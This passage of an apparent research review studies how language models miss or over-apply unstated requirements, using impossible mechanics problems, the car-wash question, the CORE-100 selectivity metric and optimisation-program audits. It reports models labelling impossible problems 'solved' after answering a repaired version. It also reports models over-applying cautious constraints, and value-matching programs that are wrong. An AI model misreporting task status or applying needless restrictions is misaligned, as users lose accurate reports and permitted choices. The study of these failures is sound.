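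Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 impossible versions. Among slightly older Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 rejected only 7, Sonnet 5 rejected 3 and Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. Skill at mechanics explains only part of this difference. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of a separate set of 25 sound problems and GPT-5.5 solved 16, but GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the impossible problems, compared with 7 for Opus 4.8.

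Three other recent Anthropic models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, failed to reject 12 impossible problems between them. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but in 11 the model then answered a repaired version of the problem and marked the original "solved". Eight of the 12 involved the beam and its gauge, where an engineer would naturally set aside one bad reading. Someone reading the whole reply would see the caveat, but a program that reads only the status would miss it. By contrast, on 14 of the 30 problems Sonnet 5 ran a check that should have exposed the flaw and drew the wrong conclusion from it.

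Models have also become better at rejecting nonsense outside mathematics. BullshitBench is a set of 100 questions built on meaningless premises. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every vendor accepted such premises at least half the time until late 2025, when new versions of Anthropic's Claude began objecting to more than 70 per cent. Arena, which published the second version of the benchmark, reports that switching on extended reasoning made most other companies' models worse at objecting, and attributes Claude's lead to training rather than to size or reasoning.

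The best models now almost always reject impossible problems, at least of the kinds that Yang and Wang wrote. This is weaker evidence about whether models leave out relevant aspects of a situation. A solver can find the contradiction in the impossible beam problem by calculating the deflection and comparing it with the gauge. But nothing in the rope problem contradicts the answer of eight pieces, so a model could reject all 30 impossible problems and still fail to account for the knots.

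### Do the scores show that models don't make sense of problems?

Strohmaier and colleagues conclude that language models "don't make sense of word problems". In their tests, five models solved almost all the standard problems but gave unacceptable answers to between a fifth and a half of the classic ones. These scores alone don't establish the conclusion, which also depends on their argument that a program that generates text token by token never builds a situation model.

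If that argument works, it applies to all five models, since they all generate text in this way. It therefore cannot explain why o3 handled contextual problems so much better than GPT-3.5-turbo. It would also apply to a model that got every problem right, so the scores neither support nor undermine it. Only evidence about what happens inside a model as it reads can show whether the argument is right.

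Strohmaier and colleagues make one claim about behaviour that their data can test, which is that a model considers the real-world context only when it cannot solve the problem otherwise. By their own definition, however, a solver can work through a contextual problem using only the given numbers. A model can answer "ten", for example, without thinking about sawing. Yet o3 took the context into account in 85 per cent of these cases, so the claim fails for most of them.

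They also blame training on the usual problem collections, which reward a single numerical answer. This explanation has held up much better. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B in different ways and scored each copy on 274 problems with missing information. They gave the most credit for asking for the missing fact, less for answering with a formula that leaves it open, and still less for simply declining.

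Training only on complete problems raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 84 to 94 per cent but cut its score on incomplete problems from 22.8 to 8.7. Another copy with the same architecture, trained on a mixture in which about 30 per cent of problems were incomplete, scored 51.7 on the incomplete problems and 91.5 per cent on GSM8K.

Fan and colleagues saw a small version of the same effect when they trained a Qwen model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to meaningless formulas. The model then declined incomplete GSM8K problems less often.

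None of this proves that the better-trained models have a situation model. Tong and colleagues produced the training and test problems by similar methods, so their model might have learned surface signs that a number is missing. Its large improvement on two collections by other researchers makes that less likely, but those collections also consist of unanswerable problems. The same architecture can do badly or fairly well depending on what it was trained on, which is evidence against Strohmaier and colleagues' conclusion. Their conclusion may still be right about particular models.

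### Is the model following a convention?

Telling a model that it is solving a mathematical word problem may act as an instruction about what sort of answer to give. The model could then detect that something is wrong with the problem and still produce a number, like the Swiss pupil who had to "have a solution". At least one answer in Strohmaier and colleagues' data seems to fit this explanation. GPT-4.1 calculated that Jill had minus three peaches, called this unusual and continued "as per the math".

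Warnings, which did little for pupils, help models more. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, gave seven models a mixture of solvable and unsolvable problems, with progressively stronger hints that a problem might have no solution. With each stronger hint, the models rejected more of the unsolvable problems, and they still rarely rejected solvable ones. Probes of the models' activations suggested that the hints mostly changed the verdict the models were about to give on a problem, and less often whether they internally represented it as unsolvable.

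Yang and Wang came closest to testing the convention directly. They re-ran four Anthropic models with a different form, which replaced the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. It contained no instruction to check the problem.

| Model | Impossible versions rejected, "cannot solve" on offer | Impossible versions rejected, "flawed" on offer | Sound versions solved, "cannot solve" on offer | Sound versions solved, "flawed" on offer |
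|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

A new label on a form should not teach a model any mechanics, so these models evidently could already reject the problems but did not. The reason seems to differ by model. Opus 5 had usually stated the flaw before, which suggests that the old form merely gave it no good way to report one. Opus 4.8 had mostly not mentioned the flaw, so the new form probably prompted it to look. The baseline is also uncertain, because Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the same problems in earlier runs with the old form but only 12 in the baseline run, and Yang and Wang could not tell why.

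Convention cannot fully explain the failures on word problems. Strohmaier and colleagues used the same opening sentence for the captain's age problem, and the models often declined to give an age. A rule of always giving a number would not explain the rope problem either, since eight and nine both satisfy it. The model would have to follow a stricter rule of calculating only with the quantities in the text.

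One way to test whether the classroom setting causes the error is to keep the rope question word for word and change only its setting. Some versions would present it as a mathematical word problem, some would have no introduction, and some would put it in a message from a person about to leave for the shop. None would mention knots or warn that the question is tricky. If the model answers "eight" in the first setting and "nine" or more in the last, it had the relevant knowledge but the classroom setting kept it from using it. If it answers "eight" in every setting, the classroom setting is not the cause. The experiment also needs a matching problem in which someone lays the pieces end to end without tying them, so that eight is correct. Otherwise, the results could not distinguish a model that accounts for the knots from one that has only become more cautious.

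A realistic setting might also make the model think harder about the situation, rather than let it report what it had already thought. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers could keep the classroom setting, require a number, and add an optional box for remarks to every problem, whether or not the problem makes sense. A model that was following a convention should write "8" and mention the knots in the box. Yang and Wang's form invited the model to find a defect, so it was not neutral.

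Researchers could also give the rope problem to a model that has learned to object to missing numbers, as Tong and colleagues' model did. If the model has learned that it may depart from the conventions of school mathematics, it should allow for knots without having practised on such problems. If it has only learned to spot missing numbers, it should still answer "eight", because no number is missing.

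## Tests of everyday decisions with an unstated requirement

In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

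The answer "walk" is a dropped aspect in its simplest form. It requires no calculation and depends only on the fact that the car has to be at the car wash. The user doesn't state this requirement because it seems too obvious. Including it changes the answer from "walk" to "drive", just as separating the planks changes ten boards to eight. If the user only wanted to buy a gift card at the car wash, the same omission would do no harm.

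The question is also not presented as a mathematical word problem, so the conventions of school mathematics cannot easily explain the error. A convention of ordinary conversation might. People who ask whether to walk or drive can usually do either, so a reader could assume that the car is already at the car wash. But the models' explanations rarely include the car's location. They are mostly based on the short distance of 50 metres and the fuel saved by walking.

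### One question and 53 models

Four days after the original post, Opper, a company that sells access to many language models through one service, published a larger test. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* describes asking each model the question ten times, with a forced choice between "walk" and "drive" and a field for reasons. Five models chose "drive", the correct answer, every time, 33 never did, and 15 gave mixed answers. Newer or larger models did not always do better. GPT-5 chose "drive" seven times out of ten, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 never did. Google's small Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite chose it every time, while the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did so only four times.

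Opper also had a polling firm put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5 per cent chose "drive". A fair number of the others probably overlooked the car. Some probably tapped a button without reading, but random tapping gives the right answer half the time, so 57 per cent of participants would have had to tap at random to account for all the wrong answers.

The written reasons show that a right answer can have nothing to do with the requirement. Perplexity's Sonar model first chose "drive", arguing that walking burns calories and that producing food pollutes. In the ten later runs it made the same argument but chose "walk" every time. A model can also mention the requirement in its reasoning and still answer wrongly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that the user might need to drive the car into the wash, then chose "walk". *The Carwash Test, Part II*, by the blogger chorrocks, describes a run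 in which DeepSeek-R1 reasoned its way to "drive" and then answered "walk".

Strohmaier and colleagues had also tested two of the models on word problems. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1 on both their classic problems and the car-wash question, which GPT-4.1 never got right. But two models and one question are far too few to establish a relationship.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) used more questions of this type, though still only five. One asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore when the boat needs repairing. Eight OpenAI and Anthropic models averaged 40 per cent on the five questions, which tied for the lowest score among 20 categories of brainteaser. Tang calls the questions trivially easy for people but did not test any people. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the number of runs, reporting ten per question but a total of 300 responses per model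 to 100 questions, which would be an average of three.

### Varying the distance

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) carried out the most thorough study of such questions in *The Model Says Walk*. They first varied the distance to the car wash to see how much it influences the answer compared with the unstated requirement.

They used seven models whose weights are public, which lets researchers read off the probability of each possible answer. They added the word "Final:" after the question and computed a score, log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive). The score is positive when "walk" is more probable than "drive", and a score of +2.2 means it is about nine times as probable. With the car wash 100 metres away, "walk" was more probable for six of the seven models in all six wordings of the question, with average scores from +2.2 to +13.8.

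Li and colleagues then repeated the question at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked about a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. The car-wash scores of all seven models fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee-shop scores, only from a lower starting point. The requirement lowered the scores by an average of between 2.0 and 10.1, depending on the model. If a model treated the requirement as decisive, its car-wash score should be below zero and the same at every distance.

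At 10 metres, for example, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored +8.4 for the coffee shop and +4.9 for the car wash. It began to prefer driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. The model responded to the difference between the errands, but it would still have recommended walking one kilometre to the car wash, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

The exception was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which preferred "drive" in all six wordings. Its score for a coffee shop 10 metres away was only +0.9, so it barely preferred walking even there, and an average shift of 2.5 was enough to keep its car-wash score below zero at every distance. Several other models had a larger shift but still got the question wrong because they started with a much stronger preference for walking.

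Li and colleagues found the same pattern for a petrol station and a tyre shop. They emphasise that each model's two curves had a correlation of at least 0.80, but any two curves that fall steadily with distance will correlate strongly. A flat line is also a stricter standard than a user needs, because a model can choose correctly without one. When they varied the price of a cheaper shop that could not provide the service, the curves again had similar shapes, yet five of six models chose correctly at every price.

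The downward shift suggests that the models represented the requirement but gave it too little weight. However, the car-wash question, unlike the coffee question, mentions a car, and that word alone might make "drive" more probable. A better comparison would use an errand that mentions the car but doesn't need it, such as buying a gift card at the car wash.

The scores also reflect the model's immediate answer, before it writes any reasoning, which can differ from the answer a user would see. GPT-OSS-120B did best in this experiment, but when Wunderlich let it give reasons, it chose "drive" in only one of ten runs.

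### Requirements that models miss most often

The next test in *The Model Says Walk* is the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), which has 500 prompts covering five types of requirement. In 142 of them, a requirement rules out the option that a prominent cue favours, such as the nearest, quickest or cheapest one. Li and colleagues gave each prompt to 14 models ten times, let them answer freely, and had another language model grade the answers.

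The models averaged 84.2 per cent on those 142 prompts. They did much worse when an object had to be present at the destination, such as the car at the car wash. The table shows the average for each type, along with results from CORE-100, a more tightly controlled test that Li and colleagues later built and ran on ten models. The last column counts choices that still respected a requirement after an edit had removed it.

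| Type of requirement | Example of the mistake | HOB: correct when it applies | CORE-100: respected when it applies | CORE-100: respected when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Walking to the car wash | 61.5% | 72.9% | 18.8% |
| Capability | Carrying a sofa home on foot | 91.0% | 92.3% | 20.6% |
| Validity | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% | 99.5% | 21.5% |
| Scope | Going to a petrol station for a tyre repair | 83.9% | 99.6% | 21.4% |
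| Procedure | Going to a shop that is closed | 81.7% | 99.7% | 28.0% |

Presence was the hardest type for 12 of the 14 models in HOB, with scores ranging from 29.4 per cent for Meta's Llama 4 Scout to 91.1 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 19 scenarios that came in three versions, accuracy rose from 70.0 to 76.1 to 84.3 per cent as the cue weakened, for example when a car wash was 2 miles away instead of 50 metres.

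Presence may be so hard because the text contains no sign of trouble. A user may well mention an obstacle such as a flat tyre or a closed shop, but the need to bring the car follows only from what washing a car involves. Pupils likewise did much better on the buses problem, where a fraction is a sign of trouble, than on the rope problem, which has no such sign. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their five types also differ in other ways.

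HOB also contains 141 rewritten prompts in which the requirement no longer applies. Eleven of the 14 models did worse on these, and the average fell to 73.9 per cent. This suggests that some models got the original prompts right by favouring the cautious option. But the comparison is rough, because the rewrites changed much more than the requirement and their length differed from the originals' by about ten words on average.

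### Why ordinary accuracy rewards caution

A model that always answers "drive" gets the car-wash question right, and so does a model that considers where the car must be. Distinguishing the two requires a question where the car doesn't need to be at the car wash, such as whether to walk or drive there to get a gift card. The first model would still answer "drive", while the second would answer "walk".

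CORE-100 contains 100 scenarios built on this idea. Each has a version where the requirement applies and one where a small edit, typically of one or two words, removes it. In one pair, the couch is too heavy to carry, and the edit replaces it with a lamp. Five people judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios. Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on the better action in each version, and if two auditors agreed that only the intended fact had changed. They fixed the selection before running any model on the scenarios.

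The original car-wash scenario seems to have failed this process. Its identifier in HOB, A1-001, is on the list of 15 candidates that people still did not validate after one rewrite. The paper gives no more specific reason. CORE-100 contains similar questions, including one about whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car. The ten models chose "drive" for that question 46 per cent of the time on average.

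Let *a* be the share of answers that respect the requirement when it applies, and *r* the share that still respect it after the edit has removed it. Ordinary accuracy, as most tests report it, is just *a*. Selectivity is

*a* − *r*.

It equals 1 for a model that always acts on the requirement when it applies and never otherwise, and 0 for a model that ignores the difference. Balanced accuracy is the average of the scores on the two versions,

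(*a* + (1 − *r*)) ÷ 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 respected the requirement in every answer when it applied (*a* = 1.00) and in 18 per cent of answers after the edit (*r* = 0.18). Its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and its balanced accuracy is (1.00 + 0.82) ÷ 2 = 0.91. Its ordinary accuracy of 1.00 therefore overstates its performance by 0.09. A model that always chose the cautious option would also have an ordinary accuracy of 1.00, but its selectivity would be 0 and its balanced accuracy 0.50.

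Subtracting balanced accuracy from *a* gives

(*r* − (1 − *a*)) ÷ 2.

Here *r* is how often a model acts on a requirement that no longer holds (over-application), and 1 − *a* is how often it misses a requirement that does hold. So ordinary accuracy overstates a model's performance whenever the model over-applies requirements more often than it misses them, as all ten models did.

| Model | Respected when it applies (*a*) | Respected when removed (*r*) | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy | Respected when it applies, presence only |
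|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.93 | not reported |

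When the ten models are ranked by balanced accuracy, Opus 4.6 drops from first to fourth and DeepSeek-R1 rises from fifth to second. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters. The human figure is inflated, though, because Li and colleagues used the same people's ratings to choose the scenarios.

A model that over-applies a requirement can still give some correct answers for reasons other than caution. When the requirement was removed, Opus 4.6 switched to the other action in 81 of the 100 scenarios, so its answers in those scenarios did depend on the requirement. In the remaining 19, it usually gave the same answer to both versions, so its correct answers there are weak evidence that it took the requirement into account.

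The two kinds of error also have different consequences. Somebody who walks to the car wash can't get the car washed, but somebody who drives 50 metres for a gift card still gets it. Balanced accuracy weights both errors equally, which is reasonable for testing whether a model responds to the requirement. But a user choosing an adviser might well prefer Opus 4.6, which never missed a requirement, to a more selective model that sometimes missed one.

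Li and colleagues' results are more mixed than their claim that "frontier models have not solved the car-wash problem". Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors on the 16 presence scenarios when the requirement applied, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 respected it 96 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4, from the same period, did so only 47 per cent of the time. They collected these answers in July 2026, so the results don't cover models released since. Those newer models may also have seen the car-wash question during training, which could teach them to answer "drive" without making them any more selective.

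### Can a better prompt fix the problem?

Jo, an independent researcher who develops an interview-coaching program, tested several instructions on Claude Sonnet 4.5, running the car-wash question 20 times with each. Without instructions, the model never recommended driving, which is the correct answer. Telling it to act as an expert adviser made no difference, and telling it that the user was at home with the car in the driveway produced 6 correct answers. Telling it to write down the situation, task, action and result, in that order, produced 17.

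The model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and as getting the person there in the three failures. The instruction contained no information about the car, so the necessary knowledge was evidently already in the model. But Jo never tried a version of the question where walking was the right answer, so the instruction may have made the model more cautious as well as more attentive.

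The improvement did not carry over to a longer set of instructions. Jo (2026) reports in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* that Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 100 runs with the short instruction. When the same four steps appeared inside the coaching program's prompt, which was more than 60 lines long, the model recommended driving in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. The longer prompt included an instruction to lead with specifics. In a separate trial with the program, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk" and only then concluded that the car had to be driven.

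Jo concludes that the model must reason before it commits to an answer. That is plausible, but the long prompt also told the model to play a candidate in a job interview, where a question about a car wash is out of place. The second study also did not test Sonnet 4.6 without the four steps, so the steps may not be the reason for its perfect score.

Li and colleagues tested three prompts with both versions of the CORE-100 scenarios. They told four models to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal down into steps and resources. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, all specified in advance, significantly improved selectivity after correction for multiple tests. Breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek-R1's already high selectivity by 0.04.

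When GPT-5.4 had to list the necessary conditions, its share of choices that respected the requirement rose by 0.4 percentage points where the requirement applied and by 4.9 points where it didn't, so it became slightly less selective. The prompt corrected almost none of the model's errors, although the model was still getting about half of the presence scenarios wrong. That error rate conflicts with Li and colleagues' explanation that the gain was tiny because the model was already near the maximum.

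The answer format may partly explain why only DeepSeek-R1 improved significantly. CORE-100 requires the choice on the first line of the reply. If the added prompts kept that rule, a model that doesn't reason before its visible reply had to choose before listing the conditions. Jo suspects that this order caused the failures with the longer prompt. DeepSeek-R1 does reason before its visible reply.

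The same instruction to list conditions had looked more effective on HOB. It raised GPT-5.4's share of prompts with ten correct answers out of ten from 65.8 to 74.8 per cent. Llama 4 Scout's share also rose overall, from 51.2 to 57.8 per cent, but it fell from 66.9 to 57.0 per cent on prompts where the requirement applied, which were the ones the instruction was meant to help with. GPT-5.4 improved by more than ten points both where the requirement applied and where it had been removed, which greater caution cannot explain. The instruction may therefore help some models when they can answer freely.

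In another paper from the same group, *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) found that every prompt they tried greatly increased over-application in all ten models, and that switching on extended reasoning did the same in four models. They report that telling DeepSeek-R1 to think step by step raised over-application by more than 50 percentage points. In CORE-100, the increase for the same model and instruction was about one point.

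The difference is probably due largely to grading. Li, Krishnan and Padman used a language model to grade the answers, whereas CORE-100 used a simple program to read off the chosen option. *The Model Says Walk* found that a grader given the requirement tends to enforce it even where it doesn't apply. Until someone re-grades the answers by another method, the CORE-100 figures are the safer guide.

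Some prompts harm performance even in CORE-100. When Li and colleagues told models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable, DeepSeek-R1's over-application rose from 12 to 43 per cent and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. Its ordinary accuracy hardly changed, so a test without the edited versions would have missed these changes.

Stating the requirement in the question worked better for the models that missed it most. It raised accuracy by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B, compared with adding an irrelevant clause of the same length. However, users can only state a requirement they have noticed, and those who have noticed it have little need for the model's advice.

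### From a forced choice to open advice

A forced choice offers the right answer as one of two options, so a model can be right half the time by chance. But it also presents the errand as a question about transport, which draws attention to the distance, and it leaves no room to ask where the car is. If a user simply asked how to get a dirty car clean, a model might never suggest going on foot, or might suggest a bucket and sponge. Because the format makes the decision easier in some ways and harder in others, we can't infer from a forced-choice score whether open advice would be better or worse.

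*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) let models answer freely. Its 1,145 requests are for help with plans that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling an electric car at a petrol station, and they include numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the flaw and declined to go ahead in 54.8 per cent of cases. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 did so in 27.1 per cent, and in another 44.0 per cent it recognised the flaw but helped with the plan anyway. The reasoning models that doubted a problem with a missing number but still solved it behaved similarly.

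These percentages do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues repeatedly rewrote the requests and selected ones that a strong model had failed. They also found that a short instruction to check whether a task is feasible greatly improved results. However, every request in that test contained a flaw, so a model that had only become more likely to report flaws in any request would also have improved.

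*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tests advice on more serious matters and includes a model released after July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol. Its 400 messages are from fictional people whose circumstances rule out the usual advice, but the messages only hint at those circumstances. In one, a doctoral student in the United States cannot attend her father's burial because of a travel ban. A model that misses the ban might tell her to apply for an emergency visa. To check that the messages contained enough clues, the researchers showed 200 of them to people who knew the regions concerned, who recognised the situation in 189.

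Another language model then scored the advice from 1 to 5 on several scales, including whether the adviser had understood the situation and whether the person could follow the recommendations. All 15 models scored lower on feasibility than on understanding. Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude that models recognise people's constraints but fail to take them into account. But comparing the two scales is risky, because a 4 for feasibility may be harder to earn than a 4 for understanding.

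Comparisons between models on the same scale are more reliable, and they show a clear improvement in feasibility. GPT-5.5 scored 2.75 and GPT-6.1-Sol scored 4.17, while no other model exceeded 3.63. GPT-6.1-Sol did less well at avoiding advice that could get the person punished by their family, employer or community, scoring 2.68 against the best model's 3.07. The benchmark has no matching messages from people who are free to take the usual advice, so we don't know whether GPT-6.1-Sol would needlessly steer them away from the police or the courts. That over-application would be much more harmful than a short drive.

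The quality of a model's open-ended advice may not show how competently it would act. An agent that has to get a car washed must find a time, make a booking and arrange for somebody to bring the car. It might at first overlook the need to bring the car, then correct the mistake when the booking form requires a registration number. Or it might explain correctly that the car has to be there and still book a slot when the owner has driven it to work.

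## Evaluations of translation into optimisation programs and formal statements

When a model answers "walk" to the car-wash question, we can't tell whether it considered where the car was. Formalisation, the translation of ordinary language into a language that a machine can check or solve, removes much of this uncertainty. The model has to write down every quantity and condition it uses, and anyone can compare these with the problem line by line. A separate program then solves the problem, so nobody can mistake an arithmetic error for a modelling error. This makes formalisation the closest available test of whether language models leave out aspects of a situation. It is also a real task, because businesses use optimisation programs to plan deliveries, staff rotas and production.

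### A school trip with five drivers

The decision variables in an optimisation program stand for the quantities somebody has to choose. The objective is the quantity to minimise or maximise, and the constraints are the conditions that every acceptable plan must meet. Software called a solver then finds the best values of the variables.

Suppose a school must take 120 pupils on a trip. It can hire buses with 40 seats for £500 each and minibuses with 15 seats for £150 each, and five members of staff have a licence to drive either. If *x* is the number of buses and *y* the number of minibuses, the objective is to minimise

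500*x* + 150*y*

subject to the constraints

40*x* + 15*y* ≥ 120 and *x* + *y* ≤ 5,

where *x* and *y* are whole numbers and neither is negative. The cheapest plan is two buses and three minibuses, at £1,450.

The description does not state that each vehicle needs a driver. A modeller who overlooks this will leave out the constraint *x* + *y* ≤ 5, and the solver will return eight minibuses, costing £1,200. That is the optimum of the program as written, but three of the minibuses would have no driver.

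If the school had eight drivers, both programs would return eight minibuses and the omission would do no harm. The program would still be wrong, because people reuse such programs with new numbers, and next year there may be five drivers. Forgetting that *x* and *y* must be whole numbers has a similar effect. With five drivers, the solver would give an obviously absurd answer of 1.8 buses and 3.2 minibuses for £1,380, but nobody would notice the mistake with eight drivers because the answer would still be eight minibuses.

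### Right value, wrong program

Most evaluations run the model's program on one set of numbers and compare its optimal value with a reference value. In the version with eight drivers, a program that left out both the driver constraint and the whole-number requirement would pass this comparison.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, measured how often this happens. They gave 484 problems to 13 models, which wrote a mathematical formulation and solver code for each one. Experts in operations research, the field that studies such planning problems, checked all 6,292 outputs and found errors in about a third. The share with errors ranged from 14.9 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5 to 86.6 per cent for Qwen3-4B, a very small model.

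In total, 4,788 outputs reached the reference value, but 580 of them, about one in eight, were wrong. Checking only the value would have passed 28 per cent of all the faulty outputs. The table shows six of the 13 models.

| Model | Reached the reference value | Fully correct | Wrong, among those that reached the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 88.6% | 85.1% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.5% | 81.2% | 5.1% |
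| Qwen3-8B | 77.5% | 72.1% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.9% | 53.5% | 24.5% |
| SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3% | 71.9% | 20.4% |
| ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B | 73.1% | 50.4% | 31.1% |

The last two models in the table had special training in optimisation. SIRL, trained with feedback from a solver, reached the reference value more often than any other model, but it produced fully correct programs no more often than Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model of similar size. Training that rewards the right value may teach a model to reach that value without representing the whole problem, though the comparison is only suggestive because SIRL and Qwen3-8B started from different base models. Similarly, training only on complete word problems improved a model's ordinary score but made it worse at detecting a missing number.

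A smaller audit found far fewer hidden errors. In *AlphaOPT*, Kong, Qu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which GPT-4o learns from its failed attempts at optimisation problems. They compared programs that had reached the correct value with reference solutions and found that only 0.8 per cent were wrong, all because of minor errors in the type of a variable. Differences in the models, the problems and the strictness of the checking could explain the gap. Even in OptArgus, the rate for one model was only 1 per cent, so the figure of one in eight does not hold for every model.

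Refai and Ahmed (2025), in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, scored programs piece by piece instead. Constraint recall is the share of the necessary constraints that a program contains, and constraint precision is the share of its constraints that match a necessary one. In a test on assigning aircraft to routes, a language model's program included two of the four necessary constraints and one that was not in the reference, so its recall was 2/4 and its precision 2/3. The program left out the capacity limits and the requirement that certain variables be 0 or 1, yet its plan had the optimal cost.

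GPT-5 made a similar error when it had to schedule aircraft landings with a minimum gap between planes. With four of the six prompts that Refai and Ahmed tried, it enforced the gaps only partly, although the task description included them. The schedule was still optimal on the test data, but in busier traffic the same program might let two aircraft land too close together. GPT-5 included every constraint when the prompt asked it to write three drafts and choose one, or to set out the variables, objective and constraints in separate steps.

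These results cover only four problems, and some of the conclusions go further than the data allow. For example, Refai and Ahmed report a correlation of 0.92 between numerical errors in a program's constraints and its distance from the optimum, but one response from Llama 3.1 accounts for nearly all of it. That response had by far the largest constraint error, and its value was off by 160 times the optimum, while no other response was off by more than the optimum. The precision score also penalises harmless additions. On a packing problem, Llama 3.1 lost a third of its precision for requiring variables not to be negative, when they could only be 0 or 1 anyway.

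### Which parts go wrong

In OptArgus, the experts found errors most often in the decision variables (17.9 per cent of outputs), followed by the constraints (9.1 per cent) and the objective (1.5 per cent). In 10.7 per cent of outputs, the code had errors that were not in the mathematical formulation, but more than half of those outputs came from Qwen3-4B. An output could have more than one kind of error.

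A typical variable error is to allow fractions where only whole numbers make sense, as with the 1.8 buses. The mistake in the planks problem is similar. Qwen3-32B made variable errors in 39.3 per cent of its outputs, four times as often as the smaller Qwen3-8B. It may often have left out the whole-number requirement, since many of its faulty programs still reached the right value. This is a guess, because the experts recorded only the broad kind of each error.

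The most relevant class of constraint error is the missing implicit constraint, Li, Guo and colleagues' term for the omission of a rule that people in the field take for granted. They distinguish three types. A program may omit a standard business rule, such as the rule that an airline crew's chain of flights should end at its home base. It may omit something that an action needs, so that an order gets loaded without occupying a loading bay. Or it may allow impossible actions, such as a warehouse robot travelling where there is no track. The minibuses without drivers are an example of the second type.

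Li, Guo and colleagues do not report how common such omissions are in the models' own outputs. Constraint errors of all kinds together affected 9.1 per cent of outputs, so missing implicit constraints affected at most that share. We don't know how many of the 484 problems had an unstated requirement that mattered, so this limit doesn't show that models usually take such requirements into account.

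AlphaOPT offers more detail about one model, GPT-4o. Whenever GPT-4o's program missed the correct value, the system looked for a program that reached it and recorded a lesson for future use. Kong and colleagues sorted the lessons into three groups, covering particular types of problem, formulation in general, and code. Lessons about code were the fewest.

Of the lessons about particular types of problem, 38.9 per cent concerned resource allocation and 31.9 per cent concerned network flows. Kong and colleagues report that models often fail to connect the parts of such problems. In production planning, for instance, a model might limit total machine time but not link each period's production to the stock carried into the next. Two thirds of the lessons about formulation concerned defining variables, including confusion between whole and fractional quantities. This agrees with the experts' findings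 in OptArgus.

These percentages are shares of lessons, not error rates. The system merges similar lessons, so an error that GPT-4o made fifty times could count no more than one it made once.

The lessons also show how a model can over-apply a correction. One lesson is that if a warehouse costs money to open, goods may leave it only if it is open. With *s* for the amount shipped, *y* equal to 1 if the warehouse is open and 0 if it is closed, and *M* a large number, the constraint is *s* ≤ *My*. Without this constraint, goods can leave a warehouse that no one has paid to open. But when Kong and colleagues compared results with and without the lessons, lessons of this kind had a failure rate of 70 per cent. GPT-4o had applied them to problems where nothing needed opening, and the unnecessary constraints caused new errors.

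### When the numbers are in tables

Most of these problems state each number in the text, where the modeller needs it. In *NLData2Opt*, Liu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) moved the numbers into separate tables, as in a company's records. In some versions, the tables contain irrelevant columns. In others, the language model has to calculate a figure, such as profit from revenue and expenses, or forecast one from past values.

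Liu and colleagues ran each program and compared its optimal value *O* with the correct value *A*. A program that failed to run scored 0, and any other program scored

1 − |*O* − *A*| ÷ |*A*|,

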